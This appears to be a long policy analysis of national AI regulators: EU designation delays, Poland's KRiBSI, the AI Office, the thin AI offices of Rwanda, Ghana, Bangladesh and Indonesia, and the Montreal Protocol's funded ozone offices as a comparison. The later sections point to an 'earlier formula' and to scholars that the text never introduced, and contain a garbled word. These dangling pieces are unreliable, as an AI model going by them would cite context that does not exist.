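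Most states have divided the work among existing regulators. In Finland, the bodies that supervise AI include the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency, and the transport and communications agency serves as contact point. Ireland appointed 15 existing bodies. A medicines inspector already knows how hospitals work, which is an advantage when the product is diagnostic software, but each body also needs someone who understands machine learning. Ireland therefore planned a National AI Office for August 2026 to coordinate the other authorities and supply them with technical expertise. The office would not supervise the market itself.

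Poland is the only member state to create a new institution as its sole market surveillance authority, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study by the Berlin policy institute interface. The new institution is called the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, or KRiBSI. The digital ministry justified the decision by arguing that AI specialists were scarce in Poland, that separate regulators would compete for the same few people, and that one expert team would cost less than many.

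Economists have made the same case for single financial supervisors, because governments struggle to keep staff whom banks want to hire. But when Norway assigned the same examiners to both banks and insurers, the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. Poland addresses this by giving the heads or representatives of its competition, telecoms, financial and broadcasting regulators seats on KRiBSI. These members may know their sectors well, but they also have their own organisations to run.

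The finance ministry objected that the Act did not require a new agency, and proposed housing KRiBSI in the telecoms regulator. The eventual compromise put KRiBSI's support staff inside the digital ministry. The September 2025 draft had provided 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years and 100 staff by 2027. Although the government had accepted that experts were scarce, the February 2026 draft cut the budget by 38 per cent, to 278 million zloty (about €65 million), and the number of staff to 70.

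The compromise also weakened KRiBSI's independence. The February draft gives authority over KRiBSI's staff to the ministry's director general rather than to KRiBSI's chair. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, points out that KRiBSI depends for staff and money on the ministry whose policies it should oversee independently. Its proposed first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, used to run that ministry's research and innovation department.

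President Karol Nawrocki signed Poland's AI law in July 2026, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Ważna zmiana dla AI w Polsce. Jest podpis prezydenta*. The law lets KRiBSI, the new AI authority, inspect companies, fine them and withdraw unlawful systems from the market, but parliament dropped planned bans and orders, Forsal.pl reported in *Nowe przepisy o sztucznej inteligencji podpisane*. In September, the lower house chose Krzypkowska as KRiBSI's first chair, subject to the Senate's consent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm*. She had told senators that the first chair would have to build the body from nothing. KRiBSI could start work in November at the earliest, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026).

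### A shared regulator in Brussels

Under the Act, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities do not have to supervise frontier models. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, The Brussels Times reported. They cover extra duties for developers of the most advanced models, who must address risks such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and national authorities can also ask the panel for help.

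This pooling spares states such as Malta and Cyprus from having to build a team able to evaluate frontier models, the most difficult part of AI oversight. Pooling is easier for the EU than for most groups of states because its members already accept laws that apply directly in their territory and a common executive that can fine companies. Poorer states have pooled inspectors in fields such as aviation, but Kenya, for example, belongs to no comparable union that could regulate a model developer on its behalf.

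The AI Office had more than 125 staff in early 2026, according to interface, but they handled policy, research and international work as well as supervising models. The office also doesn't supervise everything built on those models. If an Estonian company sells a hospital a high-risk triage tool that runs on an American developer's model, the AI Office supervises the model and an Estonian authority must supervise the tool. The two would have to cooperate, but interface found no clear guidance on how they would conduct a joint investigation.

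Amendments to the Act in 2026 moved some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Office would therefore check whether OpenAI's own chatbot meets the labelling rules. A national authority, if there is one, would normally check a small firm's chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model.

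EU rules on labelling deepfakes and disclosing the use of AI began to apply in Estonia in August 2026, but the government cannot formally assign anyone to monitor or penalise breaches until parliament acts, according to ERR News' *Estonia to adopt new EU transparency rules on AI and 'deepfakes'*. In November the European Commission criticised the delay and called on Estonia to set up supervision quickly, as ERR News reported in *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, responded that central oversight at EU level would be the best solution, and expected the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term, which follows an election due in March 2027.

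The proposal has some merit, since Poland's argument about scarce experts is even stronger for a country of 1.4 million people, and a single regulator could interpret the rules consistently across the EU. But a central body would still need staff who read Estonian and understand Estonian schools and welfare offices, and creating it would require further EU legislation. Pakosta said that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister had been leading efforts on the issue in the EU. Finland has had its own authorities since January 2026, so a government can seek a European solution and still appoint national authorities.

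### What it cost to be late

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that misses a deadline. The procedure begins with a formal letter and can end in the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start formal proceedings over the missing AI authorities. The Commission uses this power readily in other fields. In September it sent letters to 26 states over gas-market rules and to all 27 over industrial pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*. Missing an EU deadline is fairly ordinary, so the missed AI deadline doesn't by itself show that AI regulators are unusually hard to create.

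Meanwhile, the EU postponed much of the work the authorities were supposed to do. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them until technical standards, common specifications and official guidelines were available, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). Standards turn a general duty, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can test. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

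A draft report in the European Parliament proposed keeping the two final dates and dropping the link to standards, and the final law did both. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026). Fixed dates help ministries plan budgets and recruitment, but the rules will now start on time even if the standards are late. The amendments also gave states another year, until August 2027, to open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

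The August 2025 deadline for naming authorities did not move, but the postponement of the high-risk rules made it less urgent. The slow states had contributed to the postponement, since the Commission's consultations had identified delays in naming authorities as one of the obstacles to applying the Act. A government that had done nothing gained sixteen months before its missing authority would matter for most high-risk systems. The rules would probably have been postponed even if every government had met the deadline, because the standards were not ready either.

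Other duties have no such grace period. National authorities already share responsibility for the labelling rules and the Act's bans. A new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, weeks after the press counted six states with no authority.

### Authorities with names and authorities with staff

Counts of designated authorities can be misleading, because a state can rank highly without employing any AI specialists. Spain founded a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, which had about 30 employees by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute still classed Spain as partial in June 2026 because the choice of a notifying authority was only in a draft law. Hungary counted as complete after assigning the two roles to a minister and an existing accreditation body. Austria had appointed nobody, but its broadcasting and telecoms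 regulator already ran an AI service desk to support implementation.

The reports on staff and money that Viola requested would be a better guide, particularly if outsiders checked them. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped write parts of the draft Act, was pessimistic about what they would show. "Most member states are almost broke," he said in May 2025 (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*). He added that technology companies were hiring away the people regulators needed, and that even governments with money might not want to enforce rules against AI companies they had invested in. Grants to hire engineers wouldn't overcome that reluctance.

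Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. If that is right, an authority that began recruiting at the August 2025 deadline could be ready between August 2027 and August 2028, around the time the high-risk rules start to apply. KRiBSI, starting in November 2026, would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest, and an Estonian authority created in spring 2027 would not be ready before 2029. The postponement gives enough time mainly to states that met the original deadline.

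## AI offices promised in Rwanda, Ghana, Bangladesh and Indonesia

Some governments outside the EU have promised their own AI bodies, but without the wealth, legal deadline or shared Brussels office that EU members had. Chowdhury and Das (2026), two former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, compared Rwanda, Ghana, Bangladesh and Indonesia in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. They concluded in April 2026 that the four countries lacked the institutions needed to make their AI policies work. Since then, Rwanda has approved a new agency and Ghana has given some of the work to an existing one.

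| Country | Policy | Bodies promised | Money | Staff | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | April 2023 | Responsible AI Office | US$76.5 million needed over five years, US$1.2 million in hand at the start | Three senior officials at a new agency | Cabinet approved the agency in June 2026 |
| Ghana | First version 2023, current version launched April 2026 | Responsible AI Office, National AI Fund | US$270 million announced, mostly for a computing centre | Not stated | Office still a proposal in April 2026; an existing agency reviews public purchases |
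| Bangladesh | Early 2026 | Seven regulatory bodies | Not stated | About a dozen officials expected at one body | Proposals only in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | 2020 | AI Ethics Council | Not stated | None | No council in April 2026 |

### Rwanda replaces an office with an agency

*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommended opening a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry within a year. The office would coordinate other institutions, monitor the policy, represent Rwanda in bodies such as UNESCO, and administer tax relief and grants for retraining workers. Its listed tasks did not include inspecting or fining companies, so it would not have been a technical regulator even if fully staffed.

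Chowdhury and Das compare the plan's cost of US$76.5 million with the US$1.2 million raised as of 2023. allAfrica reported both figures in May 2023, shortly after the cabinet approved the policy, and described the smaller one as money "already funded or budgeted". The gap therefore reflects funding at the plan's start and does not show how much Rwanda raised later.

Much more money arrived for AI applications. By October 2025 the Gates Foundation had raised its funding for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda from US$7.5 million to US$17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The hub supports applications such as telemedicine, ultrasound scans for pregnant women and automatic marking of schoolwork. It is also supposed to offer some regulatory guidance, but none of its flagship projects concerns oversight.

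Chowdhury and Das wrote that the Responsible AI Office had not opened. But in June 2024, allAfrica reported, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, said that the ministry had established an AI office. Two years later, iAfrica described the new agency as taking over that office's duties. The ministry may have had a small AI unit that never became the body described in the policy. Neither news report gives the office's staff numbers, which would be better evidence than its name.

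Rwanda's cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that several institutions were working on AI but none had a mandate to lead. The agency's remit includes ethics and safety, but Ingabire described it chiefly as a way to put AI to use. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Their job titles cover operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, but not safety or regulation. The new operations chief previously directed the Scaling Hub.

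Hiring specialists may be harder than appointing executives. Carl Mabuka wrote in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) that when he wanted someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, he could name only two people in Kigali able to do it, and neither had time left that year. This is one man's experience, but an agency that wanted to test AI systems in Kinyarwanda would need people with similar skills.

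The agency also has no AI law to enforce. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, points out in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that the policy's five ethical principles are not legal duties. Dealers already sell cars with self-driving hardware in Rwanda, although the self-driving features are not certified for local use. Mugisha writes that if a driver switched them on and hit somebody, it would be legally unclear who was liable.

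### Ghana announces money before an office

Ghana first launched a national AI strategy in October 2023, according to Chowdhury and Das. The communications ministry released a new version for 2025 to 2035 in December 2025, as described in MyJoyOnline's *How Ghana's National AI Strategy will reshape the next decade*, and President John Mahama launched it on 24 April 2026. Ghana had already made an international commitment that February, when it endorsed a framework for responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Pulse Ghana's *Ghana pledges responsible and human-controlled use of AI in military operations* (2026).

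Ghana's government announced US$270 million at the April launch of its AI strategy, with US$250 million for a national computing centre and US$20 million for implementing the strategy, according to Ghana Guardian's *Mahama launches National AI Strategy* (2026). By October, the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, was describing the US$20 million as seed money for an AI fund, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). This may only be a change in wording, because the fund is meant to finance implementation as well as research. Neither account includes a separate budget line for the Responsible AI Office.

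Ghana's promised AI office is supposed to coordinate ministries and monitor progress over the national AI strategy's ten years, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026). The office was still a proposal when the strategy was launched. In July, the government responded to doubts about implementation by promising a delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in the autumn.

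Ghana has made more progress with training. The government had given 240 civil servants basic AI training by September and planned to train 50 "digital champions" and senior officials by December, according to MyJoyOnline's *Government to train 50 digital champions, Senior officials in AI by December* (2026). It has also named an AI contact in each ministry, George said in MyJoyOnline's *Sam George cautions ministers against reading unverified AI-generated speeches*. George said in October that analysts in ministers' offices were entering classified material into ChatGPT and Claude. The courses should make officials more careful users of AI, but basic training does not qualify anyone to audit an AI system.

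Meanwhile, Ghana is using AI for decisions that affect people's money. In February 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority introduced software at Tema port that compares the values importers declare with trade databases and flags suspicious ones before clearance. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, according to *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (allAfrica, 2026). Ghana has no AI office that importers can turn to if the software flags them by mistake.

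### Seven bodies in Bangladesh and no council in Indonesia

Bangladesh has the most ambitious design of the four. Its early 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a national language model and an oversight committee with court-like powers. Chowdhury and Das, who spent a decade in the country's bureaucracy, expect one of these bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the ICT division, most of them with no background in machine learning. If they are right and the other six bodies recruit in the same way, all seven will draw on the same small pool of officials.

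Indonesia has had the longest time to act. Its 2020 strategy covers five sectors up to 2045, but the ethics council it called for still did not exist in April 2026. In the meantime, the country suffered a major breach of its national data centre, and the police began using facial recognition without a legal framework for it. Lack of money cannot easily explain the delay, because Indonesia is the richest of the four countries per person and an ethics council does not need a laboratory.

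### Who supplies the templates

Rwanda and Ghana each planned a Responsible AI Office. Both had drafting help from FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by Germany's development agency, GIZ, and from The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. The shared name suggests that a design can spread through advisers, though it does not prove that these advisers proposed the office. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, also spreads designs through its national assessments of readiness for AI. Its report on Namibia recommends a "national responsible AI institute", according to van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*.

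The EU's AI Act is the best-known template. Scholars call the spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises the main objections to it, including that poorer countries differ from Europe in their social norms, economies and ability to enforce rules. Chowdhury and Das see the EU's influence in Bangladesh's policy, but governments do not always copy the whole model. A Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examined includes risk assessments and penalties but not the EU's risk categories. The African Union's strategy has its own risk categories, including environmental damage and threats to African values. Some of the demand for templates is local. Mugisha, for example, wants Rwanda to adopt the EU's requirement that companies manage risks throughout a system's life.

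Outside advisers save a ministry with few specialists years of work. Rwanda's policy came with a diagnosis of local conditions, consultations with more than 120 people and a plan that assigned each task to an institution. But the government has to keep paying an office's staff after the advisers finish the policy and leave. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that it is much easier to get developing countries to sign commitments than to enable them to evaluate models or regulate procurement. They recommend phasing in duties and creating an international fund to build that ability.

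Help from companies involves a more direct conflict of interest. Google committed US$2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, according to a report in the law and policy journal Just Security that Chowdhury and Das cite. They add that a Google report guided the strategy and recommended that the government use cloud services by default, which would benefit Google's cloud business.

This shows that Google had an interest in the result, but it doesn't show what Nigeria would have decided without the company. Rwanda's 2023 policy also planned a "cloud first" strategy, and the ministry named no cloud company among those that helped develop the policy. The recommendation may simply suit countries with few data centres. But a government that takes a supplier's money cannot easily show its citizens that it would have made the same decision anyway.

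Some company involvement is harder to avoid, because developers know things about their models that no ministry can find out alone. Rwanda's partnership with Anthropic includes building the capacity of public servants, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Teaching officials to use a product safely is less troubling than paying for the rules that will govern it, although officials trained on one company's product may come to prefer it. Contract terms can reduce that risk. The World Bank advises governments to require AI systems that outsiders can audit and that agencies can move to another supplier, according to KT Press' *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* (2026).

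### Income and the ability to regulate

Chowdhury and Das support their argument with the AGILE Index 2025, which compares AI governance in 40 countries. Its 43 indicators cover each country's AI development, governance environment, policy instruments and how effective those instruments are. By their account, high-income countries lead middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in the ability to implement regulation. They conclude that the gap is structural and has nothing to do with political will.

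The index cannsupport that conclusion, because a difference between two groups of countries shows only that income and governance scores are correlated. Rich countries may score higher because they can afford regulators, or because their voters and companies demand them. The comparison also leaves out low-income countries such as Rwanda. Most EU governments missed their deadline despite their countries' high incomes.

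Ghana's budget suggests that it, too, lacks an AI office by choice, since a government that plans to spend US$250 million on a computing centre could probably pay for a small office. Rwanda's case is more mixed, because it had donors for AI applications but very few specialists to hire. The question does not yet arise in most poor countries. Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries with a published AI strategy by mid-2026, according to the World Bank study that KT Press reported.

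### Giving the work to an existing agency

Ghana, like most EU states, has added AI to the duties of an existing agency, which saves the cost of a new regulator. In the autumn of 2026 George announced a technical review of all AI systems that public institutions acquire. The National Information Technology Agency (NITA) leads the review of proposed systems and the ministry coordinates the requirements, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana to review all public-sector AI acquisitions under new directive*. The requirements cover data protection, cybersecurity, compatibility with other systems, sustainability and the transfer of skills to Ghanaians.

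Ghana has little power to fine foreign developers, but it can refuse to buy from them, so a supplier that wants a government contract has a reason to answer questions from the National Information Technology Agency (NITA).

The review has gaps, however. It covers only state purchases, which excludes a bank's credit-scoring system and probably an analyst's personal chatbot account. The published requirements do not include accuracy or discrimination, which would matter most to an importer flagged at Tema. The customs software was also in use months before the directive. MyJoyOnline's report mentions no new reviewers or added budget, so NITA may have to take staff from other work. The number of systems NITA rejects or sends back for changes would be a good early sign of whether the review is more than a formality.

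Rwanda has relied on existing agencies for longer. Its utilities regulator wrote the country's ethical guidelines for AI. Its cybersecurity authority supervises the 2021 data protection law, which applies to AI systems that use personal data. This gives citizens some protection without an AI law, but the work is spread over several bodies, which Ingabire gave as a reason for creating the new agency.

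### What to build first

Chowdhury and Das advise governments to start with databases that can exchange information, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before they use AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. The case for a single regulator is strong where experts are scarce, as Poland's government also argued.

The focus on sectors is harder to apply. A health ministry can check diagnostic software and a central bank can check credit scoring, but a deepfake used to abuse a woman online belongs to no sector. Data reform could also delay regulation for years if regulation had to wait for it. Rwandan institutions lack staff and money, so they will need time to fill the data governance roles their national framework calls for, according to Cenfri's *AI readiness starts with data capability*.

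One objection to building foundations first is that people are already being harmed. Chowdhury and Das acknowledge these harms, which include biased credit decisions and unlawful facial recognition. Rwanda shows the risk of a long preparation. Its ministers chose to devote about 70 per cent of the 2023 policy to skills, and more than three years later the country still had no binding AI law. Mugisha thinks Rwanda was right to start with skills but should now pass that law.

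The objection is weaker against the training that Chowdhury and Das recommend, because they want it to come before the government uses AI, not before it regulates AI. A ministry that postpones its own facial recognition system also postpones the harm from it. But it goes without the system's benefits in the meantime, and these can be large. The customs software at Tema brought in an extra US$3 million a day on average, and few finance ministers would give that up while staff were trained. Private lenders and people who make deepfakes will not wait for civil servants to be ready, so until a regulator exists, governments have to use data protection, consumer and criminal law against them.

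## The Montreal Protocol: paying for an ozone office in every country

Rwanda and Ghana found donors for AI applications more easily than for AI oversight. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments dealt with a similar problem by paying for a small ozone office in almost every developing country. The Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

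The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That share excludes chemicals that factories use up in making other products, which the treaty allows. This production has grown since 2015 and reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). By July 2026 every party had filed its yearly data up to 2023, and only Armenia still owed figures for 2024.

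### Delay, money and a closed market

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (firefighting gases) per person a year qualify for special treatment under Article 5. The original treaty let them postpone its limits by ten years. The final deadlines for ending CFC use were 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for Article 5 countries. Article 5 countries had to freeze their use in July 1999 at the average for 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2007, according to *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's panel of technical and economic experts. The obligation was scaled only temporarily, because the final limit was zero for every country. One flaw was that a government that let imports grow between 1995 and 1997 got a higher ceiling.

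At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost compared with carrying on as before. A refrigerator factory, for example, can get help with new equipment, patents and retraining. Richer parties contribute according to the scale used for UN dues, and none pays more than 22 per cent. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer parties had agreed to pay.

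By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved US$4.49 billion and paid out US$3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported 144 countries. Those that use only small amounts of the chemicals received US$350 million, about 8 per cent of the total, because most had no factories to convert.

Trade rules put pressure on countries to join. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) bans parties from trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. The ban has covered imports since 1990 and exports since 1993. Once the main producing countries had joined, a country without its own CFC factory would have lost its suppliers if it stayed out.

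### An office, a licence and a yearly report

In June 1992 the Fund began giving governments grants for a national ozone office. These grants have since totalled about US$210 million, roughly 5 per cent of the Fund's spending, and each country now gets at least US$60,000 a year. TEAP estimates that they will require US$44.9 million for 2027 to 2029, or about US$15 million a year for all developing countries. Poland's draft law of February 2026 set aside roughly half that annual amount for a single AI authority.

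The office's main tool is import licensing, which the parties agreed to require in 1997. A company needs a licence to bring the chemicals in, and the government can divide a national quota among the importers. Once a year officials calculate what the treaty calls consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, or ODP, so that a tonne of CFC-11, the reference gas, counts as one ODP-tonne and a tonne of a weaker gas counts as less. For a country that neither makes nor exports the chemicals, consumption is the amount it imports. Whether the country has kept its promise therefore depends on one number, which a clerk can work out from import records.

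Other countries' records provide a partial check. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of their reported exports in 2024, and the treaty's secretariat sent the details to 161 destination countries. Importers named the source for only 72 per cent of their imports, according to UNEP.

Ozone officers also meet regularly in regional networks, which UNEP supports from five regional offices. They compare experience on issues such as smuggling and the safe handling of flammable refrigerants. The officers share advice, but each government makes its own decisions, so the networks do not need shared legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office.

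A committee of ten governments reviews cases of missing reports and excess consumption, and members leave the room for their own country's case. The committee asks a state in breach to explain itself and propose a recovery plan with dated limits, which then goes to the full meeting of the parties. The parties can respond with help, a formal caution or, as a last resort, the suspension of treaty rights, including trade. Some lapses still last a long time. In July 2026 the committee still had Djibouti and San Marino on its agenda over licensing systems, and one case was almost five years old.

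### The Maldives breaks its limit and recovers

The Maldives, which imported CFCs but did not produce them, joined the treaty in 1989. The Fund approved its national programme in 1993 and had granted it US$370,516 by 2002. The country's limit was 5 ODP-tonnes a year. It reported 5 in 2000 and 14 in 2001, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/26*. A market this small can easily exceed its limit, since the extra nine tonnes would fit in one shipping container.

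In November 2002 the parties asked the Maldives for a recovery plan and suggested import quotas and a ban on equipment that used CFCs. They promised continued aid, but warned that exporting countries might stop supplying the Maldives with CFCs if it did not comply. A year later they congratulated it on its return to compliance. Under the plan in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/37*, the Maldives would import no CFCs from 2003 to 2005, up to 2.3 tonnes in 2006, 0.69 tonnes in 2007 and none after that. The 2006 and 2007 allowances equal 50 and 15 per cent of 4.6 tonnes, which rounds to the country's ceiling of 5 tonnes, so the government seems to have kept the right to import what the general timetable allowed in those years.

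Consumption had already fallen to 2.8 tonnes in 2002, the year the government introduced import licences and quotas. This licensing system looks like the immediate cause of the drop, and the aid and the committee's attention probably both helped bring the system about. Aid alone cannot explain the drop, because the Fund had supported the country for nine years before it had quotas. The formal warning cannot explain all of it, because most of 2002 was over before the warning came, although officials probably expected it.

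The Maldives went on to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-destroying gases that had replaced CFCs. It imported all of its HCFCs, mainly for fish processing, hotels and air conditioning, and expected use to grow by 21 per cent a year without controls. The Multilateral Fund's *Maldives’ ambitious plan on early HCFC phase out and energy efficiency* (2025) reports that the country had cut HCFCs by 98 per cent by 2020, ten years ahead of the treaty's timetable, and completely by 2023. The phase-out may not have been complete by then, because in July 2024 the ozone office was still looking for companies to import HCFCs in 2025, according to the tender notice *Selection of HCFC importers to the Maldives for the 2025* (2024). The plan had allowed small amounts for repairs until 2025.

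The office that manages all this is tiny. In February 2024 it advertised for a project coordinator, who would report to the national ozone officer and earn 24,030 rufiyaa a month (Maldives Ministry of Environment, Climate Change and Energy, *Terms of Reference*, 2024). The coordinator would enter data, keep the accounts, organise training for technicians and answer letters. Applicants needed three years' experience and a postgraduate degree, but the degree could be in administration or project management. A similar notice from the Maldives Ministry of Environment offered a project assistant 20,160 rufiyaa.

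The project pays for both posts, which together cost about US$34,000 a year at the official exchange rate. The contracts ran for only two years, and under other treaties such posts have often ended when the project money ran out. Under the Montreal Protocol, the funding has continued for three decades. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Fund had approved US$3.4 million for the Maldives by the end of 2025, including US$295,000 for current support to the office.

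### New limits on the replacement gases

HCFC controls in the Maldives led to what the ministry calls a "tremendous increase" in imports of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added them to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. allAfrica reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026. Most developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 10 per cent by 2029 and 80 per cent by 2045. Ten others, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, have later deadlines.

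Countries have complied less consistently than the CFC record might suggest. In late 2025, 14 of 122 countries with usable data had exceeded their limits, according to the *2025 EIA Briefing to the ExCom97* (2025) from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The agency's *2026 EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) counted five. Better paperwork probably explains part of the change. Zambia, for instance, had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. Officials removed the duplicates, checked the new figures against customs records, and found that the country had stayed within its limit.

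Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its limit on controlled gases by 82 per cent in 2024. It proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the parties rejected that date as too late. Strict import limits brought the country into compliance in 2025 but left repair firms short of gas. The government then raised the 2026 quota somewhat and now promises lasting compliance by 2027.

The first HFC limits are also easier to meet than they look. For most developing countries, the baseline *B* is

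*B* = *H* + 0.65 × *C*,

where *H* is average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 and *C* is the country's older HCFC baseline, both in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The second term makes room for HFCs to replace HCFCs. If *H* is 100 and the second term is 60, the baseline is 160, and a 10 per cent cut leaves a limit of 144. The country can increase its HFC use by 44 per cent and still comply in 2029. Of 84 national HFC plans, 69 set 2029 targets above the country's average use in 2020 to 2022. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about drawing conclusions from compliance with promises this shallow. The promise does get deeper, since the final limit in this example would be 32.

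Funding is falling as the limits tighten. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only US$360 million is new. The previous three-year budget was US$965 million, and TEAP had estimated a need of US$1.23 billion to US$1.69 billion, allAfrica reported. Small countries have little room for savings, because a new regulation or customs database costs much the same for ten importers as for a hundred. TEAP found that such fixed costs took 33 to 63 per cent of the first HFC grant in seven sample countries.

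### Money, trade or an easy problem

The Protocol had several advantages at once, so we cannot tell from its overall record how much each one mattered. We can learn more from a few cases in which one was missing or weak.

North Korea lost its funding when UN sanctions ended the treaty's aid projects there, and it exceeded its HCFC limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Its government says it had promised cuts on condition that aid resumed. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states break treaties mostly because they lack the means to comply. But the government has an obvious interest in blaming sanctions, and it never asked UNEP for the free advice that sanctions still allowed. In November 2025 the parties suspended HCFC trade with North Korea, the first time they had used this penalty. The suspension may have little effect, because North Korea makes its own HCFCs and no party had reported selling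 it any since 2021.

Israel chose not to comply for a time. An emergency order in November 2023 lifted import limits for defence and medical uses, and consumption in 2024 was 4.33 ODP-tonnes against a limit of 1.60. Consumption fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes the next year, so the state evidently had the means to comply.

The effect of the trade ban is harder to observe, because countries that joined to avoid it never faced it. It must have mattered to importing countries in the early 1990s. The equivalent ban for HFCs does not begin until 2033, yet almost nine in ten parties have already ratified the Kigali Amendment, though they know the date and may be acting early because of it.

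Substitutes probably did the most to make compliance affordable. When CFCs disappeared, a hotel in Malé could keep its air conditioning by buying a machine that ran on something else. This kept *g*, the gain from cheating in the earlier formula, small, and the Fund reduced it further. However, two generations of substitutes caused harm of their own and needed new limits.

The chemicals were also easy to regulate. Few companies made them, and they crossed borders in cylinders that a customs officer could weigh, so an administrator on a two-year contract could do the work. The funding might have achieved much less if each office had needed a laboratory.

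### What the yearly reports missed

Customs records do not reveal a factory that hides its output. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, but reported production worldwide had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had nevertheless risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

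They did not need any government's figures to discover this. CFC-11 breaks down at a known, slow rate, so its concentration in the air should fall predictably once people stop releasing it. If *S* is the amount in the atmosphere and *T* is the average time a molecule lasts, then

yearly emissions ≈ yearly change in *S* + *S* / *T*.

With round figures of 5 million tonnes for *S* and 50 years for *T*, about 100,000 tonnes would break down each year. If the total fell by only 30,000 tonnes, emissions that year must have been about 70,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so some emissions were expected, but leaks should not increase suddenly. After 2012 the concentration fell only about half as fast as before, which pointed to new production.

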